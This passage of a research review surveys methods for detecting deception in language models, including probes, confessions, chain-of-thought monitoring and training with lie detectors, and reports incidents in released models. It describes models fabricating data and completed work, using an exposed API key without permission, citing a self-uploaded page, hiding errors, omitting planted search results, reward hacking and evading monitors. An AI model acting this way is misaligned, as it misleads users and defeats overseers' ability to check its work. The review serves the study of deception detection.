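Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which could all be partly right.

A model may have no access to the reasons for its own answers. When it picks a starred answer, one process may respond to the star while another writes a plausible justification from the content of the question. The model would then be making up a reason without concealing anything, and training it to answer "yes, I lied" would mean training it to report a fact it can't access. Asking about the assistant gave better results, which fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't examine the model's internals. The explanation works less well for the chess model, whose instructions give it an obvious motive to play badly. Training a different model on the same transcripts would test the explanation directly by showing whether that model generalises better.

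Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes rather than attempts to mislead. A model that isn't confident of its answer may change it because of how the user phrased the question. A detector trained on such cases would learn to recognise agreement, which is consistent with detectors transferring fairly well between different versions of sycophancy. The researchers also cite the 46% of self-sycophancy labels that changed on review, but this is weaker evidence because labels can be unreliable for many reasons.

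The prompt may also have changed what the model believed, in which case a spokesperson's account of the recall was sincere. A detector trained on such examples would learn to detect the change in context. This could explain why detectors didn't transfer between factual lies and roleplay, but the difference between knowing something from training and reading it in a prompt could also explain it.

Qwen couldn't have scored nearly perfectly if the labels were mostly noise, which limits how much wrong labels can explain. But its score doesn't show that the labels reflect what the model that wrote the text believed. GPT-5 and Qwen could both call a spokesperson's line a lie even if that model was treating the exercise as fiction.

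### Why a larger model did better than a trained one

Fine-tuning rewards any rule that separates the training examples, which may explain why thousands of labelled lies helped so little with new kinds of lie, even though a larger model did so well without any. On sandbagging, the rule "claims of inability are lies" may work as well as a general understanding of lying, but it is useless for factual lies. Hopkins and colleagues think fine-tuning may even have weakened the more general ability the model started with.

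One premise of the argument for learning from examples is that language models have absorbed the human concept of deception, and the results support it. Two models from different companies, both trained largely on human text, separated lies from honest answers in nearly the same way. If models already have the concept, teaching it is less of a problem than getting them to use it.

Scale could also help for reasons that have little to do with understanding deception. A larger model may know enough facts to spot false statements, like the judges in Aletheia's Quest, but knowing more facts wouldn't help it detect the perfect fake diamond.

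A model that reads better is also better at noticing motives, and in these tests the motives were often visible in the text. In the debate settings, the system prompt told the model to lie, which the researchers say makes those lies trivial to detect for anyone who can read the prompt. The chess prompt included a threat of deletion. The simplest prompt about "the assistant" left out system messages, so visible instructions can't fully explain its success. But the user's messages still contained clues, such as the star beside an answer or a request to get into a boss's email. Such clues may be absent when a model lies in pursuit of its own goals.

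Wang and colleagues trained a model to obey instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing about them. The model demonstrably understands the instructions, but someone who can't read the cipher can't tell whether the denial is true. They also tested a model with a hidden goal, another that did worse at maths unless the prompt contained a password, and an ordinary Claude model in two situations where it often lied.

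When each model classified its own statements, the average AUROC across the five settings was 0.82, and scores were lowest for the model with the hidden goal. So a model trained to lie doesn't necessarily hide the lie when it reads the transcript in another context. But Wang and colleagues hadn't trained these models to maintain their lies in every context, and a model that did so could be much harder to catch.

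Instead of labelling lies, they then trained the models on honest replies to prompts that encouraged dishonesty. These examples were unrelated to the five test settings. The training raised the average AUROC to 0.88 and the share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, or 65% with a suitable prompt. The gain in detection is modest, and the test models differ from Gemma, so the two studies don't show that honesty training is the better method. But they suggest that training can help with unfamiliar lies when it changes how willing a model is to tell the truth.

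### Training models to report themselves

If a model already knows that it has misled someone, training it to admit this may be easier than training a detector to notice. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short exchanges based on 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared in two exchanges, one where the model answered correctly and one where it answered incorrectly. In both, a user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

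The researchers tested the result on much longer tasks, lasting 20 to 150 turns, in which the system prompt gave the model an objective and told it to keep the objective secret. In one task, the model had to organise a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Before the training, the model always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards, its admissions had an average F1 score of 0.98, which combines the share of secret objectives it admitted to with the share of its admissions that were true. It almost never confessed to a secret objective when it had none.

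The confessions were less complete than this score suggests. Questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. Although the model had become more honest about its behaviour, it still pursued the secret objective about as successfully as before.

The model generalised impressively from such simple examples, unlike the fine-tuned lie detectors. A likely reason is that the model didn't have to recognise anything new. Its secret objective was written in its prompt, and the test counted a confession as correct whether or not the model had carried out the objective. An auditor who could read the prompt wouldn't need the confession, and the model might find it much harder to report a goal it had acquired in training.

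Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes a fine-tuned model describe in plain language the hidden behaviour it acquired in training. It detected all seven behaviours they tested, including broad misbehaviour that nobody could have predicted from the training data alone. An earlier adapter missed some of the seven and consistently reported behaviours the model didn't have. The new one made about half as many false reports, but it needs the dataset used to fine-tune the model, which outside auditors may not have.

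#### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report on their own behavior. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a user, a further message prompts it to report which instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty. Admitting to cheating never lowers the reward for the original answer, so training gives the model no obvious incentive to hide it.

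In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it admitted that it hadn't met the requirement.

Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all answers, so if the model broke its instructions in half of them, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of the violations. OpenAI attributes nearly all these failures to confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake.

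The method doesn't require anyone to know the truth about each answer. OpenAI theorizes that an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to write than an invented one that convinces the judge. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, because admitting this was the easiest way to earn the confession reward.

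*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a LessWrong discussion, includes an objection to relying on confessions from more capable models. If a model says "this is fine", checking that claim is as hard as checking the original answer. A model that can predict which false statements its judge will accept has no particular reason to confess. The human simulator in the vault poses much the same difficulty. The objector agrees that, while models are still bad at predicting this, confessions can reveal problems a person would have missed. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and hasn't yet tried it at large scale.

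### Reading the chain of thought

A monitor can also read the model's chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called this method promising but imperfect, and said that changes in how developers build models could easily weaken it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports tests in 24 environments, where monitors had to predict things like whether a model had cheated on a coding task or used a hint. As in OpenAI's coding work, monitors did substantially better in almost every environment when they could read the model's reasoning. The clearest exception was a test of sycophancy, where the reasoning revealed very little. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor.

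Follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" also helped monitors, but mainly because the model wrote more reasoning before it replied. The improvement was smaller when monitors saw only the reply. This is further evidence that a model's direct answer about its own conduct can be less informative than its other text.

#### What the reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought is useful to a monitor only if the relevant information passes through it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark in which monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an extra condition also shaped the reasoning. The starred answers are a similar case, because a mark can influence a model even if the model doesn't think about it in words.

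Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. But leaving out a hint doesn't prove that the reasoning is false. Zaman and Srivastava later found that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful according to other measures.

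Seeing a model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Exame reports on a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model monitored another for violations. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference or give the number of cases in its documentation, so this may not happen often. But even a monitor that understands deception can dismiss a correct suspicion after reading the other model's reasoning, particularly if the two models come from the same family and share blind spots.

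#### What developers reported in 2026

In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI had earlier reported that its models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that can't control its written reasoning can't easily make a dishonest plan look innocent.

By September the evidence was less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model at the time, says that Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over the text of its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It could sometimes evade its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, but the company found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking reasoning. OpenAI also reported that Astra misbehaved less than Sol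 overall. The system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, says that monitorability also declined on the standard tests.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two warning signs: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Better pretraining and some architectural changes made models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models could increase control. The researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

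These signs are indirect, though. According to Inc. Russia, the same study found that models with more control over their reasoning weren't always better at evading monitors. But there is also evidence from outside OpenAI. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

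Some of the decline depends on developers' choices. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes safety researchers who worry less about Astra itself than about other companies copying its design and taking it further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning. But in the December 2025 tests, OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can perform almost as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, though it uses more computation.

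## What happens when a detector is used in training

If developers use a lie detector's verdicts to decide which answers to reward, training can select for lies that get past the detector. Training makes rewarded answers more common, and the detector can lower the reward only for lies it catches. The lies it misses receive as much reward as honest answers, or more if the people judging them find them more appealing. When researchers only test the detector on a finished model, the model's lies have not been selected in this way.

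Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are honest, 30 are lies that the detector flags, and 10 are lies that it misses. If training eliminates the flagged lies and leaves the other answers in the same proportions, the model will lie in 10 of every 70 answers, or 14%, down from 40%, but the detector will catch none of the remaining lies. If training also makes the missed lies more common, the model could lie more often than it did before training.

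### The DolusChat experiment

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) measured which of these outcomes occurs in preference learning, where labellers compare two answers to the same question and the model learns to give answers like the preferred one. Experts who check every claim are expensive, and cheaper labellers may prefer a convincing lie. A detector could save money by sending only suspicious answers to the experts, an arrangement Cundy and Gleave call Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD).

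Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply to the same question. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, while the deceptive one says everything is normal and mentions a 12% rise in usage. A reply counts as deceptive if it contradicts the information in the prompt. This makes the labels clear, but they don't measure what a model believes.

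The procedure has four steps:

1. Use 5% of the examples, with expert labels, to train a probe on the activations of the original model, Llama 3.1 8B.
2. Run the probe on the replies in another 90% of the examples.
3. Send flagged replies to an expert and the rest to a cheap labeller.
4. Train the model on the resulting preferences.

The detector affects only the labels. Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers with a fixed rule that gives 2 points to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful reply and −1 to a detected lie. A standard formula turns these points into the probability that a labeller prefers the lie to the truth:

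undetected lie: e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 73%

detected lie: e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e¹) ≈ 12%

The 2025 paper gives the second figure as 5%, but its own formula yields 12%.

### When lying stops paying

If the detector's true positive rate is t, the average reward for a lie is

t × (−1) + (1 − t) × 2 = 2 − 3t

The truth always earns 1 point, so lying stops paying when t is above one-third.

| True positive rate | Average reward for a lie | Reward for the truth |
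|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 1 |
| 33% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 57% | 0.29 | 1 |
| 80% | −0.40 | 1 |
| 95% | −0.85 | 1 |

The method is appealing because a detector can catch more lies than random checks with the same number of expert labels. In one of Cundy and Gleave's scenarios, 10% of 120,000 replies are lies, and the detector catches 80% of the lies. Training and using it takes about 18,000 expert labels. If the experts checked 18,000 replies at random instead, they would catch only 15% of the lies. A lie would then earn 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55 points on average, compared with 2 − 3 × 0.8 = −0.4 points with the detector.

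The experiment's results differed from this calculation, however. One model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies lied in 93% of its replies after training, even though the labels favoured the truth in about 62% of comparisons.

The calculation assumes that the detector catches the trained model's lies as often as it catches those in the dataset. But training reinforces the replies that earn the most reward, and those are the 43% of lies that the detector misses. If such lies come to make up more than two-thirds of the model's lies, lying will again earn more reward on average than honesty. The detector therefore has to catch at least a third of the lies that the model tells after training, and testing it on older lies can't show whether it will.

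Harsher penalties don't solve the problem. Raising the penalty for a detected lie from 1 point to 4 would lower the break-even detection rate from one-third to one-sixth, but an undetected lie would still earn 2 points.

### Three factors that decided the outcome

Cundy and Gleave compared two training algorithms and found that the amount of exploration during learning made a large difference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the fixed pairs of replies in the dataset. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several replies to each question. A reward model, trained to predict the labellers' preferences, scores them, and GRPO reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO therefore gives the model many more chances to produce a lie that earns a high reward. The table shows three of the trained models.

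| Algorithm | Detector's true positive rate | Replies that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Before any of this training, Llama lied in about 22% of its replies, so the first and last models became somewhat more honest. DPO kept the share of lies below 25% at all realistic detector settings.

With GRPO, the detector's true positive rate mattered most. Models became mostly honest when it was above 90%, but the share of lies rose sharply to more than 85% when it fell below about 75%. The exact turning point is uncertain because the paper elsewhere puts it nearer 60%. It also depends on the reward model. A reward model that had learned from the true point values could better predict which lies would go undetected, so a more sensitive detector was needed to keep the final model honest.

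A developer trying to spend less on experts could go past this point. When Cundy and Gleave set the detector to flag 1% of truthful replies, it caught about 91% of lies, compared with about 68% when they set it to flag 0.1%. The second setting reduces the cost of reviewing false alarms, but it falls in the range where GRPO produced mostly dishonest models.

The penalty for drifting from the original model was the third factor. GRPO maximises

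J = R − β × D

where R is the reward, D measures how far the model's replies have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference model is a lightly fine-tuned version of the original. For example, if switching from honesty to undetected lies meant moving 10 units away, β = 0.1 would cost the model 1 point, cancelling the advantage of an undetected lie over the truth. With β = 0.01, the cost would be only 0.1 points.

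In the experiments, the penalty mattered most when the detector was weak. At a true positive rate of around 70%, the share of lies approached zero as β increased, while values below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies. When the true positive rate was around 90%, changing β had much less effect. The penalty protects against lying only if the reference model is honest, since it would also discourage a dishonest model from becoming honest.

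### Larger models

Larger models could make the method either safer or more dangerous. Probes separate lies from truthful replies more accurately in larger models, but a larger reward model may also need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with model size between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

In June 2026, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI reported a larger test in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They used five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen 3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They adjusted the drift penalty during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its reference model.

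When the detector's true positive rate was 99%, the share of replies that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was clear at true positive rates of at least 80% for Llama and 90% for Qwen, but weaker or absent at lower rates. The result for the largest model is less certain because the team could run few experiments at that size.

At lower true positive rates, larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly, as Cundy and Gleave had feared. Hollinsworth and colleagues think that larger models still ended up more honest partly because their reference models lied less. The results remove one reason to expect the method to fail as models grow, but 14% of replies were still undetected lies. The detector might be able to catch some of those lies, because the team counted a lie as undetected if it scored below a fixed, high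 threshold, even when training had used a more sensitive one.

The follow-up also tested SOLiD-Defer, a version that rejects every flagged reply without consulting an expert. It produced about as many undetected lies as the standard method when the detector's true positive rate was high.

The main weakness was again poor generalisation. At a true positive rate of 90%, detectors trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful replies for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that detectors trained on MASK flagged 3.7% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. For every 100,000 truthful replies from Qwen, experts would have to review at least 43,000 instead of 1,900. A detector trained on other models' text also did badly on replies written by the model being trained. At high true positive rates, it flagged more than half of the truthful replies from the 8-billion-parameter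 Llama. A detector that generalises poorly can thus still keep a model fairly honest, but only by flagging so many truthful replies that it no longer saves much expert time.

All these experiments used DolusChat, where anyone who reads the prompt can identify the lie. The team expects text-only monitors to do better than probes on DolusChat. The team did not test reasoning models or lies about information that only the model has.

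### Training on a probe's score

A model can also be trained directly to lower a probe's score, without labellers. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-14B with probes trained on instructed lies. The researchers updated the probes after every update to the model, so that the probes kept up with changes in its activations. The share of honest results on 100 MASK prompts rose from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the type of probe, with little or no loss of general ability. The researchers used MASK scores to choose which version of each model to report, which may exaggerate the gains a little, but chance alone is unlikely to explain an increase of up to 28 points.

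Updating the probes seems essential. In parallel experiments on harmful requests, models trained against fixed probes soon passed the probes completely but still gave harmful answers.

New probes trained on the more honest Qwen models still separated honest from dishonest replies, with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99. This is encouraging, but the main test used further instructed lies from the same source, and Kumar's experiments showed that a probe can get a nearly perfect score on such lies by detecting the instruction to deceive.

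In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that works on interpreting AI models, compared two ways of using a probe's score in training. The first uses the score only as a reward for each answer. The second works backwards through the probe to directly adjust the activations that produce the score. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the original probe remained largely reliable with the first method but became much less reliable with the second, even when the unwanted behaviour had become rare. Retraining the probe on the finished model restored detection in most cases. These experiments covered cheating on tasks, flattery and harmful content, so the results may not apply to every kind of lie.

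### Rewarding answers that someone can check

Another option is to give a larger reward for honest answers that can be verified automatically. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models on tasks where a bluff can earn the same reward as an honest claim. For example, a model might have to say whether a program is correct. The answer "correct" always earns b points, even if the program has a bug. The answer "buggy" earns r points, but only if the model supplies an input that makes the program fail.

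If the model finds such an input with probability p, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns p × r on average, so honesty should be the better strategy when p × r is greater than b. One of their models succeeded 73.5% of the time before reinforcement learning. At that rate, if a bluff earned 1 point, a successful attempt would have to earn more than 1/0.735 ≈ 1.36 points.

Across seven versions of the experiment, no run above this threshold ended with the model bluffing in 80% or more of the relevant cases. In one logic task, the model judged whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. Some runs slightly below the threshold also stayed honest on this task, because the model became better at backing up its honest answers before bluffing could become dominant. Rewarding honesty too heavily caused a different problem. When the expected reward for honesty was three times that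 for bluffing, two models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

The expected-reward rule predicts the outcome much better here than it did for DolusChat, probably because an input either makes a program fail or doesn't, so the check stays reliable however the model changes. A lie detector may become less reliable as the model changes. Where developers can base the reward on evidence that can be checked like a program failure, they may not need a lie detector in training.

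### Checking only, or training as well

Some people would keep interpretability tools such as probes out of training. In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training against them "the most forbidden technique", because a model may learn to evade the tools people need to audit it. In February 2026, Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, argued that research on using model internals in training is reasonable.

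A detector used only to check models, and not to train them, remains independent evidence of whether they are deceptive. On their logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov found that a probe trained before reinforcement learning, and not used in it, could still read the truth from a model that had learned to bluff. But a developer who discards every model the detector flags, and keeps retraining until one passes, may end up with a dishonest model that the detector misses. A few such decisions, though, select for models that evade the detector far less strongly than thousands of training steps would.

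The alternative is to train with the detector under the conditions that favoured honesty. Cundy and Gleave recommend a true positive rate above 90% on relevant data, an algorithm with little exploration, a strong penalty for drifting from an honest model, and a separate detector that is not used in training. Hollinsworth and colleagues add that the detector's training data should match the text that the model learns from.

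When the lies are false reports about completed work, a developer can check most of these conditions, because logs show which reports are false, including reports made after training. Using a detector in training seems reasonable there. For lies about hidden goals, nobody has a reliable set of examples on which to measure the true positive rate, so a developer couldn't tell whether training was producing an honest model or one whose lies the detector misses. It is safer to use that detector only to check the model, not to train it.

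## What has been detected in released and near-release models

Most documented cases of deception in released and near-release models are false or incomplete reports by a model about its own work. Users and developers found them without a formal definition of lying, by comparing claims with records, reading transcripts and chains of thought, and occasionally examining a model's activations. These cases may not all count as deception, because the evidence usually shows what a model did but only sometimes what it believed.

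### Claiming work that wasn't done

In 2024, OpenAI's researchers asked o1-preview, an early reasoning model, for a brownie recipe with online references. According to The Verge's *OpenAI's new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* (2024), the model acknowledged in its chain of thought that it couldn't open web addresses, which made the request impossible, but it went ahead without telling the user. The chain of thought doesn't show whether the model was trying to make the user think it had looked up the references or was just producing something that looked like the requested recipe.

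Its successor o3, released in 2025, could browse the web and run Python code while it reasoned, according to OpenAI's system card. Users soon complained that it made things up, and Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reports in *o3 Is a Lying Liar* (2025). One user, Peter Wildeford, wrote that o3 tried to sneak fabricated information into his email drafts. Another called the problem hallucination and said that spotting it was becoming a new skill.

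Both labels could be right for different outputs. The model may have no reason to doubt a fact it invents in an email. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that o3 also claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't done. Hallucination is a less convincing explanation for those claims, because an agent normally has a record of its own tool calls in its context.

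OpenAI and the research firm Apollo later tried to train such behaviour out of o3 and o4-mini. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* (2025) describes how the models learned to reason about a list of principles before acting, including one against covert actions and strategic deception. In tests, the models took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task, about 30 times less often. OpenAI conceded that its efforts to curb deception and cheating in GPT-5 had been "not perfect".

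A proof about o3's beliefs would have added little. People can check a log to see whether the model ran a piece of code, and they have to look up a claimed fact to find out whether it was invented, even with such a proof.

### Search results that Claude left out

Anthropic investigated an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in more depth. During the model's training, the company ran tests in which another AI system, the auditor, played the user and invented the results of Claude's tool calls. In one test, Claude was told in its system prompt that the user wouldn't see its searches. The auditor asked what Claude was most curious about, and Claude searched for news of interpretability research. The auditor returned fake articles about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team amid a scandal. Claude didn't mention them to the user. Instead, it said the field was making progress, "looking at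 recent developments", and wrote a summary from what it already knew.

Anthropic describes this in the model's system card as lying by omission, and as the most concerning example of deception it saw during that training. But the company doesn't think it shows a wider problem. It attributes this to training the model to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions or false content that someone plants in a model's input to manipulate it.

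To check this explanation, Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, which researchers name after the kind of text that activates them. The fake articles activated a feature for prompt injections. Just before Claude replied, a feature for ignoring prompt injections and another for "holding back one's true thoughts" became active. The researchers concluded that Claude had correctly identified the articles as planted and that it represented leaving them out as a form of concealment.

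They then had the model continue the transcript as if it were part of a document analysing the conversation, so that it wasn't speaking as Claude. The model mostly judged the reply to be an appropriate response to a possible attack, but in 12 of 30 such analyses it mentioned that someone could see the reply as uncooperative or deceptive.

Casademunt and colleagues describe the case more harshly, as a fabricated report of search results that the model knew the user couldn't verify. The two descriptions are compatible. Claude may have believed what it said about the field and misled the user mainly by implying that the summary came from the search. Checking the summary for factual errors might have turned up none, but a judge that compared it with the search log would have seen the problem immediately.

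By monitoring the activations of the same features on a random sample of training transcripts, Anthropic's researchers found the pattern in several more cases, including one where Claude silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals. But a different feature, for fraud or deception, often became active when someone asked the model to play a human character, even in a benign roleplay, so a detector that relied on it would raise false alarms.

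A proof would have required someone to decide what Claude should report. If Claude had to pass on every search result, it would repeat planted falsehoods. The reply would have satisfied a rule to leave out suspected attacks. It might have been better here for Claude to tell the user that it had ignored something suspicious, though Anthropic says that staying silent about a prompt injection is often desirable.

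### OpenAI's six reports

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six accounts of worrying model behaviour from the previous six months, together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its policy for publishing more. Two are mainly about agents finding unapproved ways to share messages and files. The others involve misleading users or tampering with the notes that models use to continue long tasks.

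Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (2026) describes a model that was asked routine questions about earnings in a California county. The model found an exposed API key (a code that gives a program access to a service) and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it invented some and presented them as data from a legitimate source.

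ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes another model that had to find lakes larger than 5 million square metres and cite a web page. It worked out the right answer using Python but had no page to cite, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited the upload without telling the user. The user was likely to conclude, wrongly, that an independent source supported the answer.

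Whether a guarantee catches deception depends on what it covers. If OpenAI had guaranteed that every figure in an answer appears on the cited page, checking that guarantee would have exposed the invented earnings but not the answer about the lakes, because the model itself had put that answer on the page.

The clearest evidence of an intention to conceal comes from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* (2026) reports that the model wrote notes to itself to hide errors from its user and made up historical data to cover its mistakes further. A note about hiding an error is evidence both that the model knew about the error and that it intended to hide it from the user. In most other cases, researchers have to infer at least one of these.

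OpenAI also found 27 instances of an unreleased model editing its own summaries. In one incident, it wrote itself instructions to disregard its normal constraints. This is alarming, but it would count as deception only if the model also misled someone about it. OpenAI warns that the six reports describe individual instances and don't show how often misalignment occurs.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

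Later that month, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more of what the company called deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, and that in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that the newspaper didn't name the evaluations.

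Jain described the problem more mildly than the headlines did, saying that the model fell short in how it "communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". That could describe a lie, an omission or a careless summary. The model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026). That tendency might lead to more false reports of success, as with GPT-5.6 Sol's coding work, but OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause.

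OpenAI could decide not to release the model just by comparing its test results with its predecessor's, without knowing what the model believed. A formal proof would have been more useful if the tests had found nothing wrong, because OpenAI would then have had to rely on those results as evidence that the model was honest.

### Reports from the end of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the company as saying that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of how that model reported its work, but the models it released were also worse than GPT-6 Astra in this respect. *AgentDecept* would call such omissions concealment. They can be harder to spot than false statements because a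 reader has to know what the report should include.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he thinks similar scores mean developers are losing ground. He accepts that a monitor that sees both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

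Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest models at the time, are versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic rated their misalignment risk as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

In December, the security company Gray Swan published rates of reward hacking for several leading models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (2026) lists 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model can exploit a flaw in a test's scoring without making a false statement, although the headline calls this lying. The figures are therefore compatible with OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra leaves more out of its reports. A model that exploited the flaw and openly said so might still score badly.

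### Censored models

Many of these incidents happened once, in a model that outsiders can't examine. Casademunt and colleagues found a kind of dishonesty that nobody created to test lie detectors, and that researchers can reproduce in models anyone can download. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, so the models often refuse to answer questions about them or make false statements.

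The researchers mainly studied two models from Alibaba, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They had another model write 960 questions on 12 topics and kept 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, limiting the number per topic. They used ten to develop the methods and 90 for the final test. To establish the facts, they had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times. They kept a fact only if it appeared in at least three answers and a third model confirmed it, which left more than 1,500 facts.

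The Qwen models seem to know many of these facts, because they sometimes answer the questions correctly and they reveal much more after training on honesty data unrelated to the censored topics. Across ten answers to each question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts before the honesty training and 73% after it, and it can't have learned the extra facts from that training. However, this doesn't show that the model knew the truth each time it said something false.

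Two simple methods worked about as well as more complicated ones at getting the larger model to answer truthfully. One was to replace the usual chat format with a document for the model to continue, in which a "Chinese AI" gives the official answer and an "Unbiased AI" then begins its own. The other was to put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the sensitive one. Putting ordinary chat exchanges there also helped, so the second method may work partly by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Both methods also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. No method eliminated false answers.

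Detecting the false answers was easier still. The researchers asked each Qwen model to judge the accuracy of its own answer, presented as if another model had written it, and the Qwen models did nearly as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini. When the researchers instead asked each model directly whether its last answer was inaccurate or biased, the smaller model answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. This fits the earlier finding that models judge transcripts better when the question isn't about themselves.

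Linear probes trained on paired prompts came close to this on the smaller model and did somewhat worse on the larger one. They take less compute to run, but the researchers chose the wording of the training prompts partly based on how well the probes did on the ten development questions.

Casademunt and colleagues suggest that lie detection may be "a surprisingly easy problem". That seems right for false statements about well-known events, but they labelled answers by factual accuracy and left out those where their measures disagreed, so a good fact-checker could do well without recognising that an answer was a lie. The censorship also looks more like a trained habit than a tactic, since a few unrelated questions and answers can weaken it. A model hiding a secret that no other model knows would be a much harder test.

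### How real cases differ from laboratory lies

Most lies in laboratory experiments contradict a general fact or something in the prompt. The cases found in released and near-release models, except for the censored answers, are mainly about what the model did or where it got its information.

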